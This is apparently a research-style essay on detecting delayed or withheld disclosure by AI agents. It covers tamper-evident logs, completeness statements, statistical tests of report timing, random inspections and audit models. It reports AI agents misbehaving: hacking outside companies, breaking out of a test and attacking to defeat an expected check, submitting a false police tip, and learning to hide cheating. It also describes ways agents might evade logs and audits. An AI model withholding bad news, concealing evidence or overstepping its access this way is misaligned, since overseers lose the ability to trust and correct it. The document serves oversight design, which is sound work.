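The other protection needs no central service. The document's hash selects several witnesses at random, and each signs the time. If a tenth of the possible witnesses are dishonest and the hash selects ten witnesses, a forger would have to try about ten billion documents to find one with only dishonest witnesses. Copies of one AI model would make poor witnesses, since whatever led one copy to sign a false time could affect all of them.

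### Alterations noticed only later

Tamper-evident logs don't prevent tampering, so someone has to check them, preferably before making a decision that relies on them. *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (Ma and Tsudik, 2008) examines an older design in which a reader depends on a trusted server to verify the log, but the server receives a full copy only occasionally. An intruder who takes over the logging machine between copies can change earlier entries without the reader noticing. The server discovers the change only when the next full copy arrives.

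In the payroll example, suppose the server copies the log on Sunday and Thursday. On Tuesday, an intruder takes over and changes Monday's failing result to a pass. The manager checks the log on Wednesday, finds nothing wrong and approves the release. The server doesn't detect the change until Thursday. Ma and Tsudik call this *delayed detection*, and it harms the manager in the same way as a delayed report.

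Their solution is a single signature that covers all the entries so far. The signing key changes as the log grows, and nobody can work out an old key from the current one. A reader can verify the whole log without the server, and the signature also shows if an intruder has deleted the most recent entries. It can't protect entries made after an intruder takes over, because the intruder then has the current key. The recorder should therefore run on a machine that the agent can't control, as it does in *aiAuthZ*.

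Crosby and Wallach go further and assume that the log's operator is untrustworthy from the start. They argue that the log is tamper-evident only if every digest has some chance of being audited. Auditors ask for proof that a particular entry is still in the log, and that a newer digest includes everything an older one did. They also have to compare the digests that different people received, in case the operator is showing them different logs.

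Random checks work well against repeated tampering. If auditors check 5% of digests, an operator who falsifies 60 of them has about a 95% chance of getting caught, but one who falsifies a single digest has only a 5% chance. A dishonest operator could falsify only one digest, when an important decision depends on it, so auditors should always check the digests that cover the days before a major approval.

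### A working limit on lateness

Web browsers already help enforce a limit on how late a log entry can be. A website proves its identity with a certificate from a certification authority, and authorities sometimes issue certificates they shouldn't. *Certificate Transparency* is a system of public logs in which website owners can look for certificates they didn't request.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) requires a log to return a signed timestamp when it accepts a certificate. The timestamp commits the log's operator to adding the certificate to the log's Merkle tree within a fixed period, the *maximum merge delay*. If the operator misses that deadline, anyone who holds the signed timestamp can prove it.

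Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, puts the usual limit on merge delay at 24 hours and reports that important logs have exceeded it several times. Browsers can stop trusting a log that exceeds the limit. Newer logs add each certificate to the tree before they return the timestamp. This makes their responses slightly slower but allows a much shorter limit, which Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* sets at one minute.

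A company could set the same limit for its agents' test results. If each result had to be entered in a log open to the manager within a minute of reaching the agent, the manager could see the payroll failure by 14:04 on Monday, without waiting for the agent's report.

The comparison has an important weakness when the holder of evidence wants to hide it. The merge delay starts when someone submits a certificate, so it doesn't limit how long an authority can wait before submitting one. Authorities have a reason to submit because browsers can reject certificates that lack a signed timestamp. A manager could likewise refuse to count passing tests that aren't in the log, but that gives an agent no reason to log a failing test it wants to hide, so failures have to enter the log automatically.

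People have to enforce even a strict limit. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes software that checks the logs almost continuously and engineers who aim to respond to incidents within 24 hours. If a log broke its one-minute limit, a day could pass before a person looked into it.

Chrome was also cautious about depending on new software. In *Discussion*, a message to log operators and others, DeBlasio (2025) explains that Chrome still required each certificate to have a timestamp from at least one older log, partly in case several of the new ones failed at once. A company that uses two recorders as a safeguard should similarly avoid running the same software on both.

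### What agent recorders cost and cover

The full system of Bindschaedler and colleagues adds little delay. In tests on 10,000 simulated events, it took a median of 48 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20 for plain logging. About one event in a hundred took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder was preparing a digest. The researchers confirmed the general pattern on real agent runs, though these contained only 38 events.

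Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that checks each tool call against a company's rules before letting it run and records the results in a signed hash chain. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls. That delay is much longer than the flight recorder's because Aegis does more work, but it is negligible compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond.

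The cost of lodging digests depends heavily on where they are lodged. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work for each digest and estimated the fees. At the prices they used, lodging one digest every ten minutes would cost about $120 a year on a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and about $360,000 on Ethereum itself. They didn't test a time-stamping company or a public log.

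Coverage is a harder problem than speed. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder protects the events it receives but can't guarantee that it receives all of them. If an agent's action bypasses the recorder, the log will omit it even if nobody has tampered with the log. They suggest that special hardware could eventually prove to outsiders that every tool call went through an unmodified recorder, but they haven't built this. *Right to History* (2026) instead proposes recording agents' actions at the operating-system level, which could in principle catch actions that never pass through a particular tool.

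An operator can also submit digests late, which leaves more time to change recent entries. A fixed schedule makes the delay visible, but only if someone outside the company checks that each digest arrives on time.

Most agent software lacks the basic protections. Nian and colleagues judge a system by whether an auditor can recover its actions, recover their context, check the actions against policy, assign responsibility and trust the record. None of the earlier work they reviewed covered all five, and only two approaches protected the record against undetected changes. Aegis covers four of the five directly. It is weaker on responsibility, because it logs which program made a call but not the full chain of people and agents who asked for it. This matters for establishing when something was known if one agent receives a result and another reports it. Nian and colleagues drew their evidence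 from tools they developed themselves, and they haven't yet shown a complete audit of a single system.

Their definition also lets a system qualify as auditable even if violations take a long time to discover, so a company that wants warnings before a decision has to set its own time limit.

### Privacy and storage

A log of everything an agent receives will contain customers' records, colleagues' messages and perhaps passwords. A company can lodge a hash of the log without revealing any of this. But a hash alone doesn't hide a short entry well, because anyone who suspects it reads "test failed" can hash those words and compare. Mixing a secret random value into each entry before hashing prevents this.

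Auditors eventually need to read some of the contents. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so a company can give an auditor access to three events out of a thousand without exposing the rest. The protection depends on cooperation, since a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could open every event in it.

*aiAuthZ* also allows deletion by making old contents permanently unreadable. It keeps the hashes and the outcome of each decision, so the chain still passes its checks. It is less clear whether this satisfies data-protection law. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that for their own version, the answer depends on the jurisdiction and on whether the remaining data could still be linked to a person. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict between detailed records and laws that require companies to keep as little personal data as possible, but don't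 resolve it.

To measure disclosure lags over several years, an overseer needs the time of each log entry and a label such as "failed test", but not the customer records that the test exposed. If the agent disputes that a test result showed the fault, however, only the contents of the entry can settle it. A company could keep the contents for as long as an approval can be reopened, then delete them and keep the times and labels.

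Storage grows quickly with the number of agents. The full flight recorder used 512 bytes per event, so an agent making one tool call a second would fill about 44 MB a day, and a thousand such agents would fill about 16 terabytes a year. Long documents and tool outputs would add to this. For comparison, Aas reports that each six-month section of Let's Encrypt's older certificate logs takes up 7 to 10 terabytes, and that the logs' annual cloud costs are approaching seven figures. Much of that expense comes from keeping the data in large databases. The newer logs use ordinary files, which are cheaper to store and faster to copy.

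### What the log leaves open

A log can show that the failing result reached the agent at 14:03, but not that the agent understood it. Later entries may help show whether it did. Three minutes after the result arrived, the agent opened the file that controls access to records, which suggests that it had noticed what was wrong. If it had gone straight on to column alignment, and the failure was one line among thousands, an innocent oversight would be more plausible. The flight recorder omits the model's reasoning by design, partly for privacy and because model providers may forbid customers to log it, so an overseer has to look elsewhere for evidence of motive.

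The log also omits anything that happens outside the recorded environment. A customer might have told the agent about the fault on Saturday through an email account that the recorder doesn't cover, so the log shows only that the agent knew by Monday. Gaps in the record of the environment itself can also mislead. Nian and colleagues point out that if a log has no approval step, either nobody gave approval or the recorder missed it. Logging the start and end of every step would help to distinguish the two.

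A precise record of when the agent learned something also doesn't guarantee a prompt report, since senders in Kolb and Zhou's model delay bad news even when it carries a timestamp. The log helps the manager on Wednesday only if a person or a program has read it by then. The simplest arrangement is for the recorder to send the manager every serious test failure as it is logged, under rules that the agent can't change.

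## Reporting duties and tests for lateness

Software can forward a failed test to the manager, but it can't forward bad news that it doesn't detect. A customer might mention a stranger's payslip in an email, or the agent might infer from several harmless-looking results that records are exposed. The manager still depends on the agent to report such cases. A reporting duty specifies which kinds of evidence the agent must report and how soon after receiving it.

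### Turning silence into a claim

Suppose the agent has one hour to report any evidence that customers' records may be exposed. It reads the customer's email at 14:00 on Monday. If it has said nothing by 15:00, it has broken the rule, but the manager can't tell its silence from that of an agent with nothing to report.

A *completeness statement*, a periodic declaration that the agent has reported everything it had to, removes the ambiguity. At 17:00 each day, for example, the agent could declare that it has reported all such evidence received before 16:00 within an hour of receiving it. On Monday it then has to report the email, make a false declaration or miss the declaration. If it reports the email, the manager has the news two days before the approval. A false declaration is falsification, and the email in the log disproves it. If the agent misses the declaration, the omission is obvious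 at 17:00.

An agent can therefore no longer withhold the email without lying or drawing attention to itself. This could matter because some models seem more willing to omit facts than to invent them, as GPT-5 was in the experiments by Guo and colleagues. But some agents in *Trilemma* made false claims, so a completeness statement wouldn't stop every agent. Neither study tested whether such a statement would make agents report more.

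The agent's declaration has to cover when it reported as well as whether it did. If the agent only had to declare on Friday that it had reported everything, it could withhold a fault from Monday until Thursday and still declare this truthfully. The agent should also have to make a declaration just before each approval, with no one-hour grace period, so that it covers everything the agent has received up to that moment.

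Vague categories weaken an agent's declaration that it has reported everything required. An agent that must report "anything important" can withhold an email and still make the declaration, because it didn't think the email was important. Naming the kinds of evidence to report leaves less room for this. Asking for numbers also helps. If the agent declares that it received 412 test results up to a particular log entry and that three failed, a program can compare both figures with the log. This comparison would also catch an agent that makes the same declaration every day out of habit.

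An agent that misread the email will make a false declaration in good faith, so a false declaration doesn't prove intent. But unlike silence, it gives the overseer a definite statement to investigate.

### Too many reports

If an overseer penalises missing reports and nothing else, the safest course for an agent is to report everything. Severity tiers can stop a serious report from getting stuck behind trivial ones, as it did in the earlier queue of 40:

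| Tier | Example | Deadline | How the manager receives it | Reports on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Customers' records may be exposed | One hour | Immediate alert | 1 |
| Important | Some payslips show the wrong tax | End of the day | Daily list | 6 |
| Minor | Columns are misaligned | End of the week | Weekly summary | 33 |

The manager now has seven reports to read on Monday, and the serious one comes first.

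The tiers also let an agent hide a fault by filing it as minor. Fixed rules can assign the tier when the test software has already labelled the failure, but someone has to judge the rest. If the manager checks five of each week's 33 minor reports at random, the chance of finding a single misfiled report is 15%. If the agent misfiles one every week, the chance of finding at least one within ten weeks is 81%.

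An overcautious agent may instead mark everything as urgent. The manager can track how many of those reports were urgent and correct the agent's judgement, but punishing every false alarm would give the agent a reason to withhold warnings it is unsure about.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, also advises AI developers to establish criteria and severity scores in advance for both incidents and near misses. It lists the scores themselves as an area for future work.

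Deadlines should apply to the first notice, not to the finished investigation. A careful tester can report within the hour that a test failed once and that a rerun is under way, then correct the report if the rerun passes. Without such a rule, a tester can use an unfinished investigation as a reason to say nothing. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation.

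### Does bad news travel more slowly?

With a reliable record of when the agent received each finding and when the manager received the report, an overseer can compare the lags for good and bad news. Suppose an agent's last ten findings look like this:

| Kind of finding | Hours from receiving it to reporting it | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse | 3, 20, 26, 41, 50 | 26 |
| Favourable | 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 4 |

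A permutation test shows how easily chance could produce such a gap. If the kind of news made no difference, any five of the ten lags would be equally likely to belong to the adverse findings. Ranked from shortest to longest, the adverse lags are 3rd, 7th, 8th, 9th and 10th, and these ranks add up to 37. Of the 252 ways to choose five ranks from ten, only seven give a total of 37 or more, so the probability of a total this high by chance is 7/252, or about 0.03.

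Ranks and medians work better here than averages, because a single report stuck in a queue for a month would dominate an average. Ranks also let the overseer include findings the agent hasn't reported yet. If the log shows that the agent has held an adverse finding for 60 hours, that finding's lag will be longer than any in the table, whenever the agent reports it.

Even a real difference in delay may be innocent, since bad news often needs more checking. The log can show whether the agent spent those 26 hours rerunning the failed test or working on something else. The overseer can also compare the delay with that for favourable findings that need as much checking.

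### Do reports cluster after reviews?

Another useful test is whether bad news tends to arrive just after a manager's decision, since the time needed to check a finding shouldn't depend on when the manager decides.

Suppose the manager reviews the agent's work once a week, and 14 of its 40 adverse reports arrived in the day after a review. If reports were equally likely to arrive on any day, one in seven would arrive on that day, or 5.7 out of 40. The probability of 14 or more is the sum, for every k from 14 to 40, of

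C(40, k) × (1/7)^k × (6/7)^(40 − k)

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k reports out of 40. The total is about 0.0009, or less than one in a thousand.

This figure depends on which days the agent reports. If it reports only on weekdays, eight of the 40 reports (one in five) should arrive in the day after a review, and the probability of 14 or more rises to about 0.02.

The manager also has to choose which day to test before looking at the data. Someone who checked all seven days and picked the one with the most reports would find 14 or more on it by chance about 0.6% of the time. A company that tested 1,000 honest agents should expect about one p-value as low as 0.0009. As with Garbo's late letters, reports that were late for the same reason count as a single observation.

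Even a cluster that isn't due to chance may be innocent, because reviews can produce findings. The manager asks a question on Wednesday, the agent runs more tests to answer it, and some of them fail on Thursday. An agent that sends a summary after each review would also produce a cluster. Both explanations should affect good news too, so favourable reports are a natural comparison. Suppose the agent also sent 60 of those:

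| Adverse reports in the day after a review | Favourable reports in the day after a review | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 40 (35%) | 20 of 60 (33%) | Reviews prompt findings or summaries of both kinds |
| 14 of 40 (35%) | 9 of 60 (15%) | Something delays bad news in particular |

In the second case, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance is about 0.02 by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two proportions. This is much weaker evidence than a probability of 0.0009, but the comparison is better because it accounts for anything that affects all reports.

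The comparison is imperfect because a reviewer looking for faults will prompt more bad findings than good ones. To correct for this, the overseer can use the log to exclude anything the agent learned during or after the review. Suppose the agent had received 11 of the 14 findings more than a day before the review, and had reported only two findings of that kind in the day before a review. An honest agent should be at least as likely to report such findings before the review as after it. If the odds were even, at least 11 of the 13 would come afterwards only about 1% of the time.

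A result like this justifies an investigation but doesn't show what the agent intended. The tests detect repeated lateness, so they would miss an agent that reports promptly for a year and then withholds one finding before the most important decision. A completeness statement just before that decision offers more protection, because it covers that specific decision.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

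AI developers are in the same position as the agent when they report to governments and the public, because they hold the logs and usually decide what to disclose and when.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) dates Anthropic's discovery of the tip to late September. The company told the police on 7 October and published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), two days later.

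| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| Late September | Anthropic discovers it | About 65 to 74 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The police criticised what they called a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip. The dates show that the full delay was nearly 12 weeks, but most of it passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. The company then took between about one week and a little over two weeks to tell the police. Nothing in these dates suggests that it deliberately withheld the news. The model's tip was a false statement to an outsider, so only the company's conduct raises a question of timing.

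The delay did little harm, because the website's system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. They found it in their records only after Anthropic told them where to look. Both organisations had therefore held the evidence since July without anyone noticing it. If detectives had received the tip and believed it, they could have spent weeks on it before Anthropic's warning arrived.

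Anthropic took even longer to find another incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three cases of unauthorised access on 30 July. The scan had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The missed transcripts contained a fourth case from January, which the company published on 9 September, more than seven months after it happened.

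Google's model Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by another laboratory. Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. This fits the economic models in which a sender discloses once other news makes silence worse, but a single case can't show why Google waited.

In principle, governments could run the same statistical tests on developers as on agents. They could compare how long a company takes to publish an investigation that clears its model with how long it takes to publish one that doesn't, and check whether bad news tends to follow product launches. For now, there are too few public incidents for these tests. Companies also release incidents in batches, so several with the same publication date reflect only one decision about timing.

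### What the law requires

The main rules differ in what they cover, how quickly a company has to report and when the deadline starts to run:

| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The article names no starting event | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident | In force |
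| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| US federal process | Immediate disclosure, according to the White House task force | No starting event announced | Voluntary and still in development |

The EU duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They run from when the company learns that its model was involved.

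The EU rule's first test concerned its scope as well as its timing. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company reported this to the EU's AI Office. According to Fischer and Presta, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They add that it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the hack at all, since it caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

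SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly. One category, which comes close to misleading overseers, covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside tests meant to elicit such behaviour and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent's late report of a payroll fault would not qualify.

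New York's act and a similar law in Illinois, SB 315, will shorten the limit to 72 hours. They use essentially the same definition of an incident, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI system's escape from its controls has clearly met that definition so far. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also started the reporting period when a developer had enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident had happened. Under that wording, a company couldn't postpone the deadline by waiting for a final conclusion.

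The federal process began in October 2026 with the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force. Hoefer reports that the task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that its leaders warned they would not tolerate "delayed notification". However, Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force discussed no new laws or rules. The meeting started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is responsible for building the reporting system.

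The voluntary guidance covers far more than the state laws do. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. Hoefer thinks this definition fits another of Anthropic's cases, in which a model that was supposed to fill in a practice form found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August.

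The guidance also covers near misses, which Hoefer values because they can show which safeguards repeatedly come close to failing. But companies are not legally required to follow the guidance, and the laws with firm deadlines apply to very few incidents.

### Clocks that start at awareness

A deadline that runs from discovery limits how long a company can keep quiet about an incident it knows of. It does nothing about how long the company takes to find out. Two imaginary companies show the problem under California's 15-day limit:

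| | Days from incident to discovery | Days from discovery to report | Total | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A searches its logs every day | 1 | 16 | 17 | No |
| Company B searches its logs once a year | 300 | 5 | 305 | Yes |

Company A breaks the rule and Company B complies, even though the public waits 18 times as long for B's report. A company that never searches its logs would have nothing to report, so a stricter deadline after discovery gives companies more reason not to look.

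In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic's notice to the police would probably have met a 15-day limit and missed a 72-hour one, if either had applied. The result would have been the same if the company had discovered the tip in December and taken just as long to notify them.

If the reporting deadline ran from the date of the incident, slow detection would be penalised. But a company that found a year-old incident would already have missed the deadline, so reporting it would mean admitting a violation. The rule would also treat a well-hidden incident the same as one anybody could have found.

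A better approach is to give developers a separate deadline for searching their records. If they had to search transcripts of tests on the open internet within 30 days, the search covering the Philadelphia tip would have been due by 17 August. With a further 15 days for reporting, the police would have been told by 1 September, five weeks earlier than they were. The regulator could then penalise a developer for failing to search, but not for discovering something late after a proper search.

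Searching is expensive and can miss cases, even with AI to help. After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic found no further cases of similar or worse severity. This finding resembles a completeness statement, and it is useful because Anthropic specified which records it searched, how it searched them and what level of severity the finding covers.

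The details of a declaration matter because an honest one can still omit a case. If Anthropic had declared in July that it had disclosed every case of unauthorised access it knew of, that would have been true, but the January case would still have been missing. If the declaration had also listed the 141,000 transcripts, someone else could have noticed which ones were absent. The limit on severity matters too, because Anthropic considered the cases it published in October, including the submission of sensitive forms, much less severe than the earlier ones, so they didn't contradict its September finding.

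Companies have a legal reason to be vague about these details. Hoefer points out that a candid report may help a plaintiff or prosecutor by revealing when a company discovered a problem and what its engineers knew at the time. Any test for lateness needs the same facts. A government could let companies submit their timelines confidentially, or limit how courts may use an early report, although injured people might then find it harder to prove their claims. Hoefer cites work by GovAI, an AI governance think tank, that recommends finding ways to encourage candid and early reporting.

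An overseer can count an agent's reporting deadline from when the log records that evidence reached the agent, whether or not the agent understood it. Otherwise, the agent could delay the deadline by leaving a results file unopened. It could also put off running a test that it expected to fail, so the overseer should set the testing schedule and investigate any missing test.

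## Inspection timing and independent channels

An overseer can also inspect the agent's work without waiting for a report, by comparing what the agent has already reported with its log and finished work. Inspections are better at exposing delayed disclosure when the agent can't predict them, the evidence survives until they happen, and the overseer has a source of information the agent doesn't control.

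### Fixed and random dates

Suppose the manager in the payroll example inspects the agent's work every 30 days, on dates the agent knows. If the agent withholds a fault just after an inspection, it knows the next one is about a month away.

If the manager instead inspects at random, at a constant rate that averages one inspection every 30 days, the agent can't count on any safe period. The chance of an inspection within the next week is always 1 − e^(−7/30), or about 21%, however recent the last one was.

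However, ordinary problems take longer to find under the random schedule. If a problem arises at a random moment, the average wait until the next inspection is 15 days under the fixed schedule and 30 days under the random one. The wait is longer because the random schedule has some very long gaps, and a problem is more likely to arise in a long gap than in a short one.

Random inspections also rarely catch a short delay while it is happening. The payroll agent withholds the fault for the two days before the approval, and an inspection has only a 6% chance of falling in that time. A later inspection can still find the delay in the log, which may deter the agent but doesn't help the manager on Wednesday. To catch the fault in time, the manager would also have to inspect just before each major approval.

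### Combining the two

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, work out when random inspections are best and when periodic ones are. They model a firm whose quality changes over time and depends partly on its effort. The firm profits from a good reputation, and a regulator can pay to learn the firm's current quality.

Regular reviews are best if the regulator mainly wants information, because it learns the firm's quality at each inspection and would learn little more from another visit the next day. If it mainly wants to keep the firm working hard, random inspections at a constant rate are cheapest, because the firm then has the same reason to make an effort every day.

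When both aims matter, the best policy is for the regulator to leave a firm alone for a "holiday" after each inspection. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and the rest at random, at a constant rate. The table compares the two simple schedules with an illustrative mix. In the mix, the holiday lasts 20 days, and the next inspection comes on day 20 for half of the agents and an average of 20 days later for the others. All three schedules average one inspection every 30 days.

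| | Known dates | Random | Holiday, then random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest period the agent knows is safe | 30 days | None | 20 days |
| Average wait for a problem that arises at a random moment | 15 days | 30 days | 20 days |
| Share of problems that wait more than 30 days | 0% | 37% | 20% |

The best schedule also depends on how misconduct affects the length of the assignment. Suppose an agent loses its assignment if it fails an inspection. If the agent maintains a system that would probably crash within days of being neglected, an inspection a month away is a weak deterrent, because the assignment would probably have ended by then. Random dates deter neglect better in this case, because an inspection could come tomorrow. If the agent is working towards a single result, such as a finished repair, neglect makes the assignment last longer. The assignment will probably still be running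 on a known inspection date, so fixed dates can deter neglect with fewer inspections than random ones.

An agent that monitors live payroll software is closer to the maintenance case. Random inspection dates also work better when evidence fades, since an agent that knows the date can behave well just long enough to pass the inspection.

An overseer who announces random inspections has to carry them out, even when everything seems fine and an inspection looks like a waste of money. In *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), the inspector can't commit to random inspections and does best with regular ones, which it suspends while the agent is reporting its own non-compliance. An overseer could make the commitment credible by using a public random number, published each morning, to decide whether to inspect that day. Nobody could then skip an inspection unnoticed, and the agent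 couldn't learn the date in advance.

The same choices arise when outsiders inspect AI developers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a predictable schedule may give a company time to curate documents or influence how its staff behave. It notes that unannounced visits are standard in nuclear safeguards, drug manufacturing and food hygiene. Evaluators could instead hold a review whenever something important changes, but they would rely on the company to tell them, and it could delay the review by telling them late.

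### When the agent can hide the evidence

Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, drop Varas and colleagues' assumption that an inspection always reveals the truth. In their model, a provider sets an agent's objective and audits some of its work at random. The agent can follow the rules or break them, and if it breaks them, it can also put effort into hiding the evidence.

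More frequent audits make breaking the rules less attractive, so some agents stop. Those that keep breaking them are more likely to face an audit, so they benefit more from hiding the evidence and hide it more thoroughly.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, agents gain between 0 and 60 points by breaking a rule, with every value equally likely, and lose 100 points if an audit finds the evidence. An agent can give up 50*h*² points to cut the chance that an audit finds the evidence by a fraction *h*. Halving the chance therefore takes 12.5 points, and erasing the evidence completely takes 50. A rule-breaker's best choice of *h* equals the probability of an audit.

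| Chance of an audit | Agents that break the rule | Chance that auditing a rule-breaker finds the evidence | Share of all audits that find a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84% | 90% | 76% |
| 50% | 38% | 50% | 19% |
| 80% | 20% | 20% | 4% |

Raising the audit rate from 10% to 80% cuts violations by about three-quarters. An overseer who looked only at the audit results would see a 95% fall and might conclude that the problem was almost gone. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, draws the same warning from the working paper. With report timing, a stricter overseer may see fewer unexplained late reports because agents have become better at explaining them.

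Bigger penalties don't solve the problem while agents can erase the evidence. Any agent can avoid the penalty by giving up 50 points to erase all the evidence, so the one in six that gain more than 50 points from breaking the rule will still break it.

A durable record changes this. Suppose a log outside the agent's control ensures that an audit finds the evidence at least a quarter of the time, however hard the agent tries to hide it. Even if the provider audits only 1% of tasks, a rule-breaker facing a 24,000-point penalty would lose at least 0.01 × 0.25 × 24,000, or 60 points, on average, so no agent would gain by breaking the rule.

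An employer couldn't impose such a penalty on a human employee, who has limited wealth and can quit. Gans and Holden point out that an AI provider writes the training objective, including the size of the penalties. They conclude that rare audits can deter every type of agent in the model if the evidence survives and the agent can't learn in advance which work the provider will audit.

Large penalties also fall on honest agents when auditors make mistakes. If 1% of audits wrongly treated an innocent delay as deliberate, an honest agent would lose 2.4 points per task on average in this example. It might respond by reporting everything or by avoiding work where delays are likely.

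When the agent can erase the evidence, Gans and Holden recommend making concealment harder or reducing what the agent gains from a violation. Giving credit for stopping is one way to reduce the gain. If the agent earned 15 points for reporting that it couldn't finish a task within the rules, a violation would be worth at most 45 points more than stopping. That is less than the 50 points it would lose by erasing the evidence, so a large enough penalty would deter every agent.

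Gans and Holden discuss an incident that gives the model some support. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and compromised parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Many of the agents had already got the answers they needed by unauthorised means, but they kept attacking because they expected a check on how they had got them and wanted to defeat it. OpenAI's grader ran no such check, so expecting one was enough to prompt concealment. We can't tell from one incident whether more audits would have led to more concealment. Testing that would require running the same task at different audit rates.

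Concealment can also spread through training without any agent planning it. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) models training in which 18% of attempts initially cheat openly and 1% cheat and conceal it. After developers start penalizing the cheating they detect, honest work comes to dominate on tasks the agent can solve, but concealed cheating comes to dominate on tasks it can't. Honest reports dominate on the unsolvable tasks only if they are rewarded enough, which is another argument for giving credit to an agent that stops. A second learning method gave the same outcomes, but only when the agent knew which tasks were solvable.

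### Rules that change with the agent's record

Overseers usually deal with the same agent repeatedly and can adjust how much authority it has as they learn about it. In 2026, economists began adapting *mechanism design* to such agents. This field studies rules that give people reasons to act honestly.

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study a single round of decisions in which the designer knows neither the agent's goals nor its abilities. They assume that an agent can conceal an ability but can't fake one, which makes an ability like hard evidence. An agent that finds a payroll fault proves that it can find such faults. If it finds none, it may lack the ability, there may be no fault to find, or it may be holding back.

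Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, extends the analysis over time. Monitoring results can change what the agent is later allowed to do, so future access to tools or greater autonomy can reward honest reporting now. The framework gives a reason to extend authority in stages, as does Axelrod's work on constant stakes.

Tian also finds that better monitoring gives the designer more options, but that telling the agent everything the monitor finds isn't always best. For example, a manager who told the agent about every late report the monitor had found would also reveal which ones the monitor had missed. But an agent that never learns why it lost authority can't correct an innocent mistake. The results are theoretical, and neither paper tests whether real agents respond to the incentives this way.

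### Jones's lemma

Inspections are easier to evade when the overseer has only one way to learn about the work. R. V. Jones, a physicist who led British scientific intelligence during the Second World War, observed that a fake is much easier to detect when people examine it through several channels at once. His example was the strips of metal foil that bombers dropped to create false echoes on enemy radar. The foil worked best when the defenders relied on radar alone, and on a single frequency, because it didn't sound like an aircraft and strips cut for one wavelength were less effective at others.

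Jones gave naval mines as the opposite case. A mine that explodes only when it detects a ship's magnetism, sound and water pressure together is hard to trigger with a decoy, because a decoy that imitated all three would be very similar to a ship.

The CIA-sponsored study of deception maxims turned this into *Jones's lemma*, which holds that deception becomes harder as the number of channels available to the victim increases. The lemma also holds that, within limits, the more of those channels the deceiver controls, the more likely the victim is to believe the deception.

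Extra channels help against delayed disclosure because the overseer needs only one of them to reveal the problem in time. Suppose customer complaints, a separate testing team and a check of access records would each take nine days on average to reveal the payroll fault, independently of one another. A single channel has a 20% chance of revealing it within the two days before the approval. With all three, the chance of at least one warning in that time is 49%, and the average wait for the first warning falls from nine days to three. But the overseer also has to believe a channel that contradicts the others. The Germans failed to do this with the transmitters on their V-1s.

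### Several reports from one summary

Channels are independent only if the agent can't control them all by controlling one. Suppose a manager has a status message from the agent, a green light on the project dashboard, and an email from a colleague who thinks the release is ready. The dashboard takes its status from the agent's message, and the colleague has read the same message. If the agent left a fault out of that message, the fault is missing from all three.

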